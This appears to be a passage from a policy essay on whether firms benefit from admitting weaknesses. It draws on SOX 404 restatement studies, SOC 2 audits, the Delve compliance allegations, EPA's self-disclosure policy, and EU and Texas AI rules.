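The unraveling argument fails here in a way that the economists' models don't cover. FedRAMP's reviewers took the missing diagrams as bad news. One of them told Justice officials that whenever the team had managed to see inside the system, it had "uncovered an issue". But FedRAMP was no longer willing to accept the consequences of acting on that inference. According to the reviewers, Amazon and Google did more work to reach the same status. The delay hurt Microsoft, and Bergin complained that it was holding back sales, but agencies could use GCC High throughout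 the review, and FedRAMP's public marketplace listed it as "in process".

Microsoft maintained that its product met the requirements, and the reviewers recorded the deficiencies, so this was not a case of candid disclosure. It is better evidence of what buyers do once they know about a gap. When a buyer already depends on a product, w0 and w1 may be almost equal, in which case the vendor has little to lose by admitting a gap and little to gain by closing it.

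GSA, which runs FedRAMP, now says the programme's role is to give agencies enough information to make their own decisions, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". On that view, FedRAMP has done its job if its cover report lists a service's many deficiencies. This approach relies on each agency having someone with the time and knowledge to act on the report, and ProPublica found that many don't. FedRAMP itself has about two dozen employees left.

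Agencies could soon be in the same position with AI. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares Microsoft's earlier offer of a "free" security upgrade with the 2025 agreements that gave agencies discounted AI tools. A discount brings a tool into daily use sooner, perhaps before anyone has finished reviewing it. If the vendor then sends the agency an honest list of gaps, the staff who read it will already be relying on the tool.

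## Audit reports that admit weaknesses

An agency that can't easily replace a product will keep it whatever the vendor admits, so a case like GCC High is weak evidence of whether vendors benefit from candour. Company accounts provide a better test. US public companies must report every year whether their financial controls work, and some that say they do later have to correct their accounts. Researchers can compare what happened to these companies with what happened to those that had admitted a problem in their earlier reports.

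### Section 404

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Section 404 concerns internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. A simple control is a rule that the employee who records a sale can't also check it.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has two parts, which Cunningham described to a congressional subcommittee in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025). Under 404(a), a company's managers assess its controls in the annual report. Under 404(b), its outside auditor also gives an opinion on them. A company's revenue and the value of its publicly held shares determine whether it needs the auditor's opinion (Audit Analytics, *SOX 404 Disclosures*), and most public companies are exempt.

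Managers have to report any material weakness, which is a flaw in the company's financial controls serious enough that a material misstatement could go undetected. If there is even one, they must call the controls "ineffective", so they can't report a partial score such as 98 out of 110. The accounts may still be accurate, because a weak control makes errors more likely but not certain.

Suppose Norbury, an invented pump manufacturer, lets one clerk both record and check its sales. In 2023 its managers report that the controls are effective. In 2025 Norbury discovers that it counted $30 million of sales twice and issues a restatement, a correction to its published accounts. If the clerk's double role let the mistake through, the 2023 report was wrong, and anyone can look that up. Software buyers almost never find out so clearly whether the answers in an old questionnaire were accurate. Restatements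 are also common enough to study. Cunningham reports 479 by US public companies in 2024.

### Most companies gave no warning

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose errors could be linked to weak controls. Every company therefore had something to admit, but only 32.4% had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong. Most of the companies and their auditors had instead called the controls effective. The share that gave a warning also fell over time, so a drop in reported weaknesses did not necessarily mean that controls were improving.

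Cunningham cites more recent figures, for 2013 to 2022, from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. Only 8% to 26% of the control reports issued before a material restatement named the relevant problem. In another 50% to 60% of cases, the company named it only afterwards. These figures don't show that candour has declined, because the Center set a stricter test than Rice and Weber by requiring a company to admit the right weakness. Cunningham, who wants Congress to exempt more companies from 404(b), uses the figures to argue that the reports give investors little warning.

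Rice and Weber also found that companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if they were in financial distress, had a new auditor or new managers, had admitted problems before, or had an auditor who put in more effort.

Much of this fits the vendor's formula. A company about to sell shares has more to lose by admitting a problem, just as a vendor does when the contract is large. New managers have less to lose, because they can blame a weakness on their predecessors. An auditor that also earns consulting fees from a client has more to lose by upsetting it. Auditors who do more work find more weaknesses, so some of the silent companies probably didn't know about theirs.

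The result on big audit firms is harder to interpret. Rice and Weber warn that the firm assessing the controls also audits the accounts, so it affects which companies restate and therefore which ones enter the sample. But a smaller study of a different group, *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls*, found a similar pattern. It compared 56 companies that amended their 2004 control reports to add a material weakness with 344 that reported one straight away. Large companies, clients of the Big 4 audit firms and companies paying a higher share of non-audit fees were again more likely to have missed or omitted the weakness at first.

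Outside auditors are still useful. Among companies that had claimed effective controls, the rate of later restatements was 46% higher where only managers had reported on the controls than where an auditor had also given an opinion, according to Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009). Company size may explain some of the difference, since the companies exempt from the auditor's opinion are smaller and may have fewer accounting staff.

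### Candid companies fared worse

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) examined what happened to 659 companies after they restated their accounts between November 2004, when section 404 took effect, and 2010. Only 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand. Of the other 525, 314 explicitly acknowledged weak controls when they restated. So 30% of the companies that admitted a weakness at some point had done so in time to warn investors, close to the share in the earlier paper.

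If section 404 worked as Congress intended, companies that wrongly claimed effective controls should have suffered more than those that admitted weaknesses. The researchers compared four penalties, and the candid companies fared no better on any of them and usually fared worse. The differences in this table come from *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, the American Accounting Association's summary of the paper.

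| Penalty after a restatement | How much more likely for companies that had reported weaknesses |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class action lawsuit | 5% to 10% |
| New chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15% to 26% |
| New auditor | 6% to 9% |

The summary is unclear on whether these are percentage points, and the evidence on SEC action is weaker than the rest, according to the abstract of *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* The researchers controlled for the misstatement's size and duration and the share price reaction. They got the same result when they looked only at cases with evidence of intentional misreporting, where a regulator would have had the best reason to punish a false control report.

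In the vendor's formula, a restatement pushes p, the chance of being caught, close to 1, because it exposes the weakness whether or not the company admitted it. But the researchers found no sign that companies faced an extra penalty for hiding it. If F, the penalty for being caught, is near zero, so is the expected penalty for a false answer, however often someone catches it. More frequent checks therefore help only if someone acts on the results.

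### Why an admission hurts

Rice and colleagues think an admission makes it hard for managers to plead ignorance later. Weber explains in the UConn School of Business' *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* that investors who sue over false accounts must prove intent. If Norbury had reported weak controls over sales in 2023, the investors' lawyer could argue that its managers knew the figures might be wrong and published them anyway. Because Norbury reported effective controls, its managers can say the error surprised them. Weber adds that the SEC also has an easier case against managers who admitted up front that something was wrong.

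The clean report could itself be a false statement, and the researchers argue that federal law on misleading statements covers it. They concede that the law would be difficult to enforce here, because assessing controls involves a lot of judgement. Norbury's managers, for example, can say they considered the clerk's double role and thought it a minor flaw.

This is L, the legal cost of an admission, though the company pays most of it only if something later goes wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose a company that admits a weakness has a one in ten chance of restating later, the admission adds 7 percentage points to the chance of a lawsuit after a restatement, and a lawsuit costs $20 million. L is then 0.10 × 0.07 × $20 million, or $140,000, which a public company can easily afford. The chief executive and finance chief, who decide what the report says, may care more about their jobs. If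 the admission also adds 20 percentage points to the chance that one of them loses their job after a restatement, the overall increase is 2 points.

Larkfield's position is a little different because it admits the weakness to the customer. Suppose it tells the hospitals that its support staff have no second login step, and a thief then uses a support account to read patients' letters. The patients, or anyone else harmed, can quote the form to show that Larkfield knew. The hospitals will find it harder to claim that Larkfield deceived them, since they read the answer and bought the system anyway. Investors who bought shares after a warning are in a similar position to the hospitals, yet candid companies still faced more lawsuits.

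### Other explanations

Companies that admit weaknesses may simply have worse ones. The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017) describes a study by Donelson, Ege and McInnis of some 14,000 auditors' opinions. Fraud was discovered within three years about 80% or 90% more often at companies with reported material weaknesses than at companies in general. Of the 127 fraud cases, 36 followed such a report, and in three-quarters of those the fraud was already under way when the auditor reported the weakness. If the candid companies in the 2015 study had worse weaknesses, investors and boards had better reasons than their candour to act against them.

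The controls for the size and length of the misstatement weaken this explanation without ruling it out. A $30 million error could come from one clerk's carelessness or from a badly run finance department. Financial distress could also matter, since Rice and Weber found that distressed companies were more likely to admit weaknesses, and these companies tend to replace their chief executives anyway.

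Some of the penalties may have been for failing to fix the problem. Cunningham cites an early study of 733 companies that reported material weaknesses through 2006. Only 59% corrected them within a year, and 30% were still reporting the same weakness three years later. If Norbury had admitted the clerk's double role in 2023 but left it in place until the restatement in 2025, its board would have had good reason to dismiss the finance chief, and the dismissal would look like a penalty for candour in the data. Companies may also replace a finance chief as part of fixing the weakness.

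A bigger limitation is that the study covers only companies that restated. If Norbury had admitted the weakness, hired a second clerk and never published a wrong figure, it would not be in the sample, even though its candour might have prevented the error. Cunningham cites another study that found the quality of companies' earnings figures improved after they corrected a weakness that section 404 had led them to disclose. The penalties in the table therefore show how much candour hurts a company that has to restate anyway. They don't show that a company with a weakness is better off hiding it.

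Auditors also respond when a company admits weaknesses. Belina (2018), in *Occurrence and Consequences of Surprise Internal Control Disclosures*, links disclosed weaknesses to higher audit fees and delayed audit reports. These may reflect extra work rather than punishment, because an auditor who can't rely on a company's controls has to check more transactions by hand. But the company pays the higher fee even if its accounts turn out to be right. Investors may offer little in return. Cunningham thinks sophisticated investors often consider these disclosures irrelevant or a repeat of what they already know, while passive ones rely on them as a general safeguard.

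### SOC 2 reports

Section 404 covers a company's accounts, so it won't reveal whether an AI vendor protects patients' letters. For that, technology vendors commonly give buyers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm describes and tests the vendor's security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Having a report can decide whether a vendor wins a contract, according to Sherry, in *The Delve Scandal*, an article for the business magazine *Inc.*

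The vendor first describes the system the report will cover and lists the controls it uses to meet the criteria. The criteria always cover security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

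Suppose Larkfield promises to close the accounts of departing staff within one working day. Sixty people left during the year. The auditor checks 25 of them and finds that two kept their access for a week. The auditor lists this in the report as an exception. Larkfield can add a response, such as saying that it has since automated the process, but the auditor generally doesn't test that claim.

The auditor then decides whether the exception matters enough to change the overall opinion. If Larkfield also reviews all accounts every month, and would soon have noticed the two that were still open, the auditor may give a clean (formally, "unqualified") opinion. If nothing else covered the risk, the auditor may issue a qualified opinion, which means that the vendor's claims hold except in stated respects. An adverse opinion means that the claims don't hold overall. An auditor who can't get enough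 evidence can decline to give an opinion.

A vendor can therefore show a buyer a SOC 2 report that lists several small failures but still has a clean opinion. This is more lenient than section 404, under which one material weakness makes the controls ineffective, or a spreadsheet that buyers filter for "no". It also gives buyers a reason to read the list of tests as well as the opinion. An exception is more informative than a weakness the vendor chose to admit, because the auditor picked the sample. A vendor with a bad report can still withhold it and say that the audit isn't finished, and buyers may be unable to tell.

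### A clean report with three gaps

Larkfield could get a clean SOC 2 report without fixing any of the three gaps that concern the hospitals.

| Gap | What the report would probably contain |
|---|---|
| Larkfield keeps logs for 90 days and the hospitals want a year | A passed test, if Larkfield's own control promises 90 days |
| Larkfield hasn't tested the current version against prompt injection | Nothing, unless Larkfield lists that test among its controls |
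| Support staff have no second login step | An exception if the support tool is in scope, and nothing if it isn't |

The logs pass the audit because the vendor largely writes its own controls, and the auditor checks them against general criteria instead of the hospitals' list. The report could omit prompt injection because the criteria are much older than this kind of AI product and don't name the attack. A good auditor might still ask about it as a security risk.

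Leaving out the support tool is the most troubling option, because the staff who use it can open patients' letters. An auditor should object if the description misleads readers about the service. But the vendor writes the first draft of that description, and a buyer who sees only the finished report may not realise that a support tool exists. Larkfield can also exclude its suppliers' controls, including those of any company it rents its language model from. The hospitals then need the supplier's report as well.

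In a SOC 2 audit, the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, as cloud vendors do with the assessors who check them for the federal government. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but a national board set up under Sarbanes-Oxley oversees those auditors. Accounting firms mainly review one another's SOC 2 work under an AICPA programme. If non-audit fees help keep auditors quiet about weak financial controls, a small firm that depends on SOC 2 clients could face similar pressure. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares what is happening in the market to the mistakes that destroyed Enron's auditor. RISCPoint works in the same trade and may gain if buyers distrust its cheaper competitors.

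It is hard to test SOC 2 reports the way Rice and Weber tested control reports, because vendors usually share SOC 2 reports in confidence and don't have to publish a correction when a clean one turns out to be wrong. A data breach is the nearest thing to a restatement, but whether a company suffers one depends on luck as well as on its security.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies collect evidence for SOC 2 and similar audits. It promised to use AI agents to finish in days what usually takes weeks or months. Sherry reports that Delve raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million and said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers. Some of those customers process US health data, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

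On 18 March 2026, an anonymous author using the name DeepDelver, who claimed to work for a former Delve customer, published a post accusing the company of faking compliance. DeepDelver alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened, and relied on "Indian certification mills" to approve reports without proper checks. The post drew partly on a spreadsheet that someone had emailed to Delve's customers in December, which allegedly linked to hundreds of SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver said the reports used identical wording to describe how well a particular security procedure worked.

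Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it said that it doesn't issue audit reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and sign the results. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve described its ready-made board minutes and policies as templates that customers must review and change, and said that reports based on the same standards naturally share much of their wording.

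The point about wording is partly right. Two companies that use the same login control can reasonably describe it in the same sentence. Identical test results would be more suspicious, particularly if hundreds of companies all had no exceptions. Delve also says that customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. That may be harmless if the draft contains only the system description, which the vendor is supposed to write, but it would be a serious problem if the draft already contained the auditor's conclusions.

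Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded more in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting any automation that interacted with auditors' work. Kaushik maintained that the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and that the evidence pointed to a malicious attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal its data. The Tech reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, described this as "parting ways".

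In another statement, Delve offered customers a free repeat audit, a free penetration test and formal letters from their auditors to show buyers. These would help a buyer check a report. Delve would still introduce the customer to the auditor for the free audit, so a cautious hospital might ask the vendor to find its own auditor.

If the allegations are true, many of Delve's customers may have unknowingly given buyers false reports. Buyers had little chance of noticing until a leak made it possible to compare the reports, because a hospital that reads one SOC 2 report can't tell that hundreds of others contain the same sentences.

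The customers responded in different ways. Lovable, which makes software for building apps with AI, said it had moved to a competitor in late 2025. Scape told users in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and operated independently of Delve. Bland, which builds AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor "out of an abundance of caution". Wispr Flow's chief technology officer went further, writing a day after the first post that an internal audit had found gaps "between policy and implementation" and that the company was already fixing them, Sherry reports.

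Wispr Flow had less to lose by admitting weaknesses than Larkfield would on an ordinary form. Buyers already doubted any report prepared through Delve, so w1, the chance of winning with a clean claim, had fallen for every company that used Delve. Buyers would have learned more from the admission if Wispr Flow had named the gaps and given a date for closing them.

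## Legal relief for firms that report their own violations

Companies that admitted weak financial controls before restating their accounts fared no better than those that hadn't, but no rule had offered them any benefit for doing so. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made polluters a clearer offer since 1995. If a factory finds its own violation, reports it quickly and fixes it, the EPA waives most or all of the penalty. Researchers have compared factories that accepted the offer with similar ones that didn't, which provides some evidence of what happens after a firm reports itself. The EU and Texas have since adopted AI rules that look similar, but a firm can benefit from them without admitting anything.

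### What EPA offers

Civil penalties under US environmental law generally have two parts. One recovers what the firm saved by breaking the law. The other, the gravity-based part, punishes the firm according to how serious the violation was. The EPA waives the whole gravity-based part for a firm that meets all nine conditions of its Audit Policy, and 75% of it for a firm that meets all but the first.

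| Condition | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | Find the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system |
| Voluntary discovery | Find it without relying on monitoring or auditing that the law already requires |
| Prompt disclosure | Report it in writing within 21 days, or sooner if another law says so |
| Independent discovery | Find and report it before a regulator probably would have, whether by investigating or through a tip |
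| Correction | Fix it and repair any harm, usually within 60 days of discovery |
| Prevention | Take steps to stop it happening again |
| No repeats | Have had no closely related violation at the same site in three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites in five |
| No excluded violations | Have caused no serious actual harm or imminent and substantial danger, and broken no specific order or consent agreement |
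| Cooperation | Give EPA what it needs to decide whether the firm qualifies |

Suppose a paint factory called Teasel has saved $50,000 by running without a required filter, and EPA would add a gravity-based penalty of $200,000. If an inspector finds the violation, Teasel owes $250,000. If Teasel finds it in an audit and meets every condition, it owes at most $50,000. If an employee happens to notice the missing filter and Teasel meets the other eight conditions, it owes up to $100,000.

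EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the notice that set out the revised policy, explains that the agency keeps the right to collect the savings because firms could otherwise profit by complying late and undercut competitors that had paid for their filters on time. EPA may waive this part too if the savings are insignificant.

The 21 days begin when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. Under a rule like EPA's, Larkfield's time limit for reporting its shortened log storage would start on the day the engineer responsible had reason to think the change broke a requirement, even if no manager knew.

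A firm that qualifies can also generally expect EPA not to recommend criminal prosecution, even if it did not discover the violation systematically, as long as it acted in good faith. The Justice Department makes the final decision, and individuals can still face charges. EPA also promises not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations. This matters to a firm deciding whether to audit, because the report could otherwise show inspectors where to look.

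EPA rarely refuses relief under the exclusion for serious harm. Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and the agency refused relief on this ground fewer than a dozen times, according to an EPA passage quoted in EHS Daily Advisor. One refusal involved a release that forced an evacuation, and another an employee's death. Refusals may be rare partly because firms with violations that serious seldom apply.

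Many of the disclosures concern paperwork. According to the National Law Review, about 55% of the violations fall under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires facilities to report the hazardous chemicals they hold or release. Other violations are more serious, such as sending hazardous waste to an unauthorised site or failing to install pollution controls.

### When reporting pays

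A firm that has already broken the law faces a slightly different choice from a vendor filling in a form. Let S be what it saved, G the gravity-based penalty and p the chance that a regulator catches it. If it stays silent, it can expect to pay p·(S + G). If it reports and gets full relief, it pays S. Reporting is cheaper when

p > S / (S + G)

For Teasel, that is $50,000 / $250,000, or one in five, so it should report if it thinks its chance of being caught is higher than that. With only 75% relief, the threshold rises to two in five. If EPA also lets Teasel keep the savings, any chance of being caught is enough to justify reporting.

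A larger penalty makes the offer more attractive because the relief saves Teasel more. If G doubles to $400,000, Teasel should report at any chance above one in nine. Lowering penalties for everyone would make the offer less attractive. The calculation leaves out the cost of the filter. Including it would raise the threshold, because Teasel must buy the filter within about 60 days if it reports but could put off the purchase if it stays silent.

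Firms seem to report more violations when they have reason to expect an inspection. *Turning Themselves In*, a study of which companies used the Audit Policy, found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Larger facilities and those that an EPA initiative had narrowly targeted were also more likely to disclose.

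The study also examined two kinds of state law that EPA opposes. Immunity laws protect firms from penalties for violations they report, while privilege laws let firms withhold audit findings from investigators. It found some evidence that immunity laws encouraged disclosure and none that privilege laws did. If that is right, firms worried more about penalties than about keeping damaging records, though the finding may not apply where private lawsuits are the main threat.

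### What happened after facilities reported

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reported that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that disclosed their own violations. These firms also improved their regulatory compliance and environmental performance, which suggests they deserved the lighter scrutiny.

In an earlier version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), Toffel and Short used records of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, including inspections from 1991 to 2003. For each facility that disclosed a violation, they looked for others in the same industry that hadn't disclosed one but had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed. They tracked these facilities from two years before the disclosure to five years after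 it, and compared the change at disclosing facilities with that at their matches.

The study measured environmental performance by counting "one-time releases" of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank. Regular audits should prevent some of these by catching worn equipment or lapsed staff training. This part of the analysis covered only facilities that had to report toxic releases. The table shows the 2008 results. A clean record means no violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before it.

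| Change relative to similar facilities that didn't disclose | All disclosers | Clean record | Recent violation or enforcement action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time toxic releases | 20% fewer | 23% fewer | 7% fewer (not statistically significant) |
| Inspections | 17% fewer | 23% fewer | No significant change |

Overall, releases fell by about 0.35 a year per facility, in a sample that had averaged 1.7 a year beforehand. The odds of a facility having any such release in a year fell by about 43%.

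In the 2008 version, a confession predicted better behaviour only if the facility already had a clean record. The abstract of the 2011 version does not mention this division and attributes the improvements to disclosing firms in general. It also adds regulatory compliance, an outcome the 2008 version did not test. The 2008 results suggest that a regulator check a firm's record before trusting its confession, while the 2011 conclusion supports trusting disclosers more widely.

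The gap between facilities with clean records and those with poor records was clearer for inspections (p = 0.02) than for releases (p = 0.06). A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. The 7% fall at facilities with poor records may be a real improvement that the data were too noisy to confirm.

Inspections fell even though EPA had not promised that they would. Its staff disagreed about what a disclosure meant. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to see disclosures as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a firm that disclosed, while another would be more suspicious, because a facility that makes a mistake in one area is "probably making mistakes in other areas". On average, regulators seem to have been less suspicious of firms that disclosed, or at least to have decided that inspecting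 a facility that had just reported its own problems was a poor use of time.

### Could the choice to report explain the results?

Facilities choose whether to disclose, so those that do may differ from the rest in ways unrelated to the policy. Disclosure is also linked to recent inspections, which complicates comparisons over time. If a facility discloses a violation after an unusual year with three inspections, it will probably have fewer the next year, whatever regulators think of its honesty.

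The matching deals with much of this, since the comparison facilities had the same number of inspections in the same two years. The researchers also controlled for the time since each facility's last inspection. They found no significant difference between the two groups' trends in inspections or releases during the two years before disclosure. Ordinary ups and downs in inspections are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

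Matching on past records can't rule out a change that the records don't show. Suppose Teasel hires a stricter environmental manager, who reports the missing filter in March and replaces the old storage tanks in June. Leaks would fall after the disclosure, but the new manager would have caused both. The facilities also reported their own one-time releases. Honest auditing might turn up more of them, and the study would then understate the improvement. But a facility that kept lax records would look better than it was.

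The new manager matters little to an inspector deciding where to go next, because Teasel's confession is still a sign that it is likely to have fewer leaks. The same would be true for a hospital deciding whether a candid vendor is more reliable than its rivals. A legislature considering a similar offer for AI firms needs to know more, because if disclosure only reveals which firms were improving anyway, a bigger reward may attract firms that aren't improving.

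The study also measured the reaction of regulators, who, unlike customers, can't switch to another supplier. EPA makes its compliance agreements under the policy public, so Teasel's customers could learn about the filter, but the researchers did not examine sales. The results are better evidence of how a regulator might treat a self-reported violation than of w0, the chance that a candid vendor wins a contract.

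### The EU's good-faith year

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out ways to meet those duties. Most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The Commission promised to treat signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. From 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026, it did not consider them in breach, as AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real GPAI Deadline* explains. A developer could therefore sign before it had finished setting up the model tests it was committing to run.

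A developer only had to sign to receive this treatment. It did not have to publish the commitments it had missed or promise a date for meeting them, so the list of signatories did not show which parts of the code each developer was following. The Commission also gave up very little by making the promise, because its power to fine developers, whether or not they had signed, did not begin until the year was over.

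The year may still have encouraged some private candour. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about assessing and reducing serious risks. Developers could describe a weak safeguard while the Office had no power to fine them. But a developer that hadn't fixed the safeguard by August might worry that its description would prompt an investigation. EPA reduces this worry by attaching the relief to the violation a firm reports, so Teasel keeps its discount after the 60 days are over.

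The enforcement powers began on 2 August as planned. The AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, restrict or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission said beforehand that it would continue and perhaps intensify its dialogues with developers, and might use the new powers where dialogue was not enough. A developer that admits a gap can therefore hope for dialogue first, but the Commission described no fixed discount like EPA's. After four months, it is too early to tell whether developers that volunteer a gap do better than those that wait for the Office to ask.

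These duties would generally not apply to Larkfield, which rents its language model from another company. An amendment postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Many vendors of finished products therefore have no penalty to seek relief from yet.

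### Texas

Texas's AI law (Texas Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026 and gives firms two ways to avoid a penalty.

One form of relief is a chance to fix the problem. If the state's attorney general decides that a firm has broken the law, the office must send a written notice naming the provisions involved, then wait 60 days before suing. If the firm fixes the violation in that time, changes its internal policies where necessary and sends a written statement with supporting documents, the attorney general can't sue over it.

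A firm owes $10,000 to $12,000 if it doesn't fix a curable violation or if it breaches its written statement. An incurable violation costs $80,000 to $200,000, and a continuing one can add $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The lowest range is a small penalty for a false written statement, unless the daily fines also apply.

The cure period gives a firm good reason to fix a violation once it gets the notice, but very little reason to report it earlier. Suppose a firm discovers a curable violation in January. If it says nothing and the attorney general sends a notice in October, it can fix the problem by December and pay nothing. Reporting the violation in January would not have saved it any more money. Under EPA's policy, by contrast, a firm that waits for the regulator generally loses its relief.

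The other protection is a defence for firms that look for problems. A court cannot hold a firm liable if the firm discovered the violation through testing, including red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The defence also covers violations discovered by following state agencies' guidelines, through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, or through an internal review by a firm that substantially complies with a recognised framework such as NIST's profile for generative AI.

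This gives firms less reason to avoid testing, because in Texas a bad result can become a defence. But the provision does not expressly require a firm to report the violation to the state or fix it by a deadline, though a court might read such conditions into it. Read literally, it means a firm could find a violation by testing, tell nobody and still use the test as a defence. Even a customer's complaint might count as feedback, whereas a third party's complaint to EPA can disqualify a polluter from relief.

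Firms may also rarely need the defence, because much of the law prohibits only intentional conduct. For example, it bars a firm from building an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, or developing one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. If a red team finds that a chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm by accident, the developer probably hasn't broken this law. None of Larkfield's three gaps clearly breaks it either.

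Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the law limits the state to punishing a few intentional harms but expands its power to investigate. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's safeguards, the metrics the firm uses to evaluate it and "any known limitations". A vendor that has tested its product carefully will have more to hand over than one that hasn't. EPA's promise not to routinely request audit reports addresses this concern more directly.

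### Inspections, clear rules and known penalties

The main differences between the offers are what earns the relief and what the firm would otherwise pay.

| Offer | What earns relief | Must the firm report first? | Penalty without relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Reporting and fixing a violation, plus the other conditions | Yes | Savings plus a gravity-based penalty |
| EU good-faith year | Signing the code | No | No Commission fine during that year |
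| Texas cure period | Fixing a violation within 60 days of notice | No | $10,000 to $12,000 if curable, plus any daily fines |
| Texas testing defence | Finding the violation through testing or another listed route | No | $10,000 to $200,000, plus any daily fines |

EPA also backs its offer with inspections. Its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* reports more than 14,000 compliance checks that fiscal year, including visits, record reviews and information requests. Over the same period, EPA processed 538 self-disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, roughly one for every 26 checks, covering 957 facilities.

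In Texas, the attorney general's special power to demand information about AI systems depends on consumer complaints. If a landlord's AI system rejects tenants because of their race, they may never find out, so they wouldn't know to complain. The EU is better placed to find violations because only a few companies develop the most advanced models and the AI Office already talks to them. The office could examine each company far more often than EPA could visit every paint factory.

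Environmental violations are also often easier to recognise. Teasel knows whether it filed a chemical report by the deadline or fitted a filter. A model developer has to judge whether it has done enough to "assess and mitigate systemic risks", and the AI Office could disagree with it in good faith. A developer that reports a weak safeguard might therefore be admitting to something the Office would not have considered a violation. EPA tells unsure firms to disclose anyway and let the regulator decide, but that advice is easier to follow when the discount is already fixed.

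Teasel's lawyers can also estimate both parts of its penalty before it reports. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €300 million, but the actual fine could be far lower or zero, so the developer can't work out how much it would save by confessing. The amounts in Texas are known, but a firm that fixes a curable violation in time doesn't have to pay them.

EPA may now be weakening one of these supports. On 5 December 2025, the acting head of its enforcement office issued a memo that, according to *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (Fish and Walkley, 2026), makes compliance the main goal of civil enforcement, ahead of "prolonged negotiation or aggressive enforcement". K&L Gates' *Navigating EPAs New Enforcement Playbook* (2026) criticises the memo's wording as vague and asks whether inspections should now resemble audits, with recommendations instead of findings.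 If they do, Teasel could wait for an inspector, accept the recommendation to fit a filter and pay little more than if it had reported itself. The law firm also notes that the memo exempts most conventional EPA cases, so the change may be small. A fall in self-disclosures from fiscal 2026 onwards, particularly for the minor violations most likely to be treated more gently, would suggest that firms were responding to the memo.

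## Model cards and what they leave out

An AI developer that doesn't report where its model goes wrong usually hasn't broken the law. That information normally belongs in a model card, a document the developer publishes on what the model does, how it was tested and where it falls short. Developers often call the document for a finished product a system card. The EU and California now require disclosures about safety risks, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that these laws mainly cover models above a certain level of computing power. Other developers largely decide for themselves what to include in their model cards.

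### What belongs on a card

Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed model cards in 2019. According to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the idea came from nutrition labels on food and the datasheets that accompany electronic parts. A full card covers how the developer trained and evaluated the model, what people should and shouldn't use it for, and its known limitations, such as biased training data or a maximum text length. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the developer writes the card as a text file. The standard template has a section for bias, risks and limitations, but the developer can skip it.

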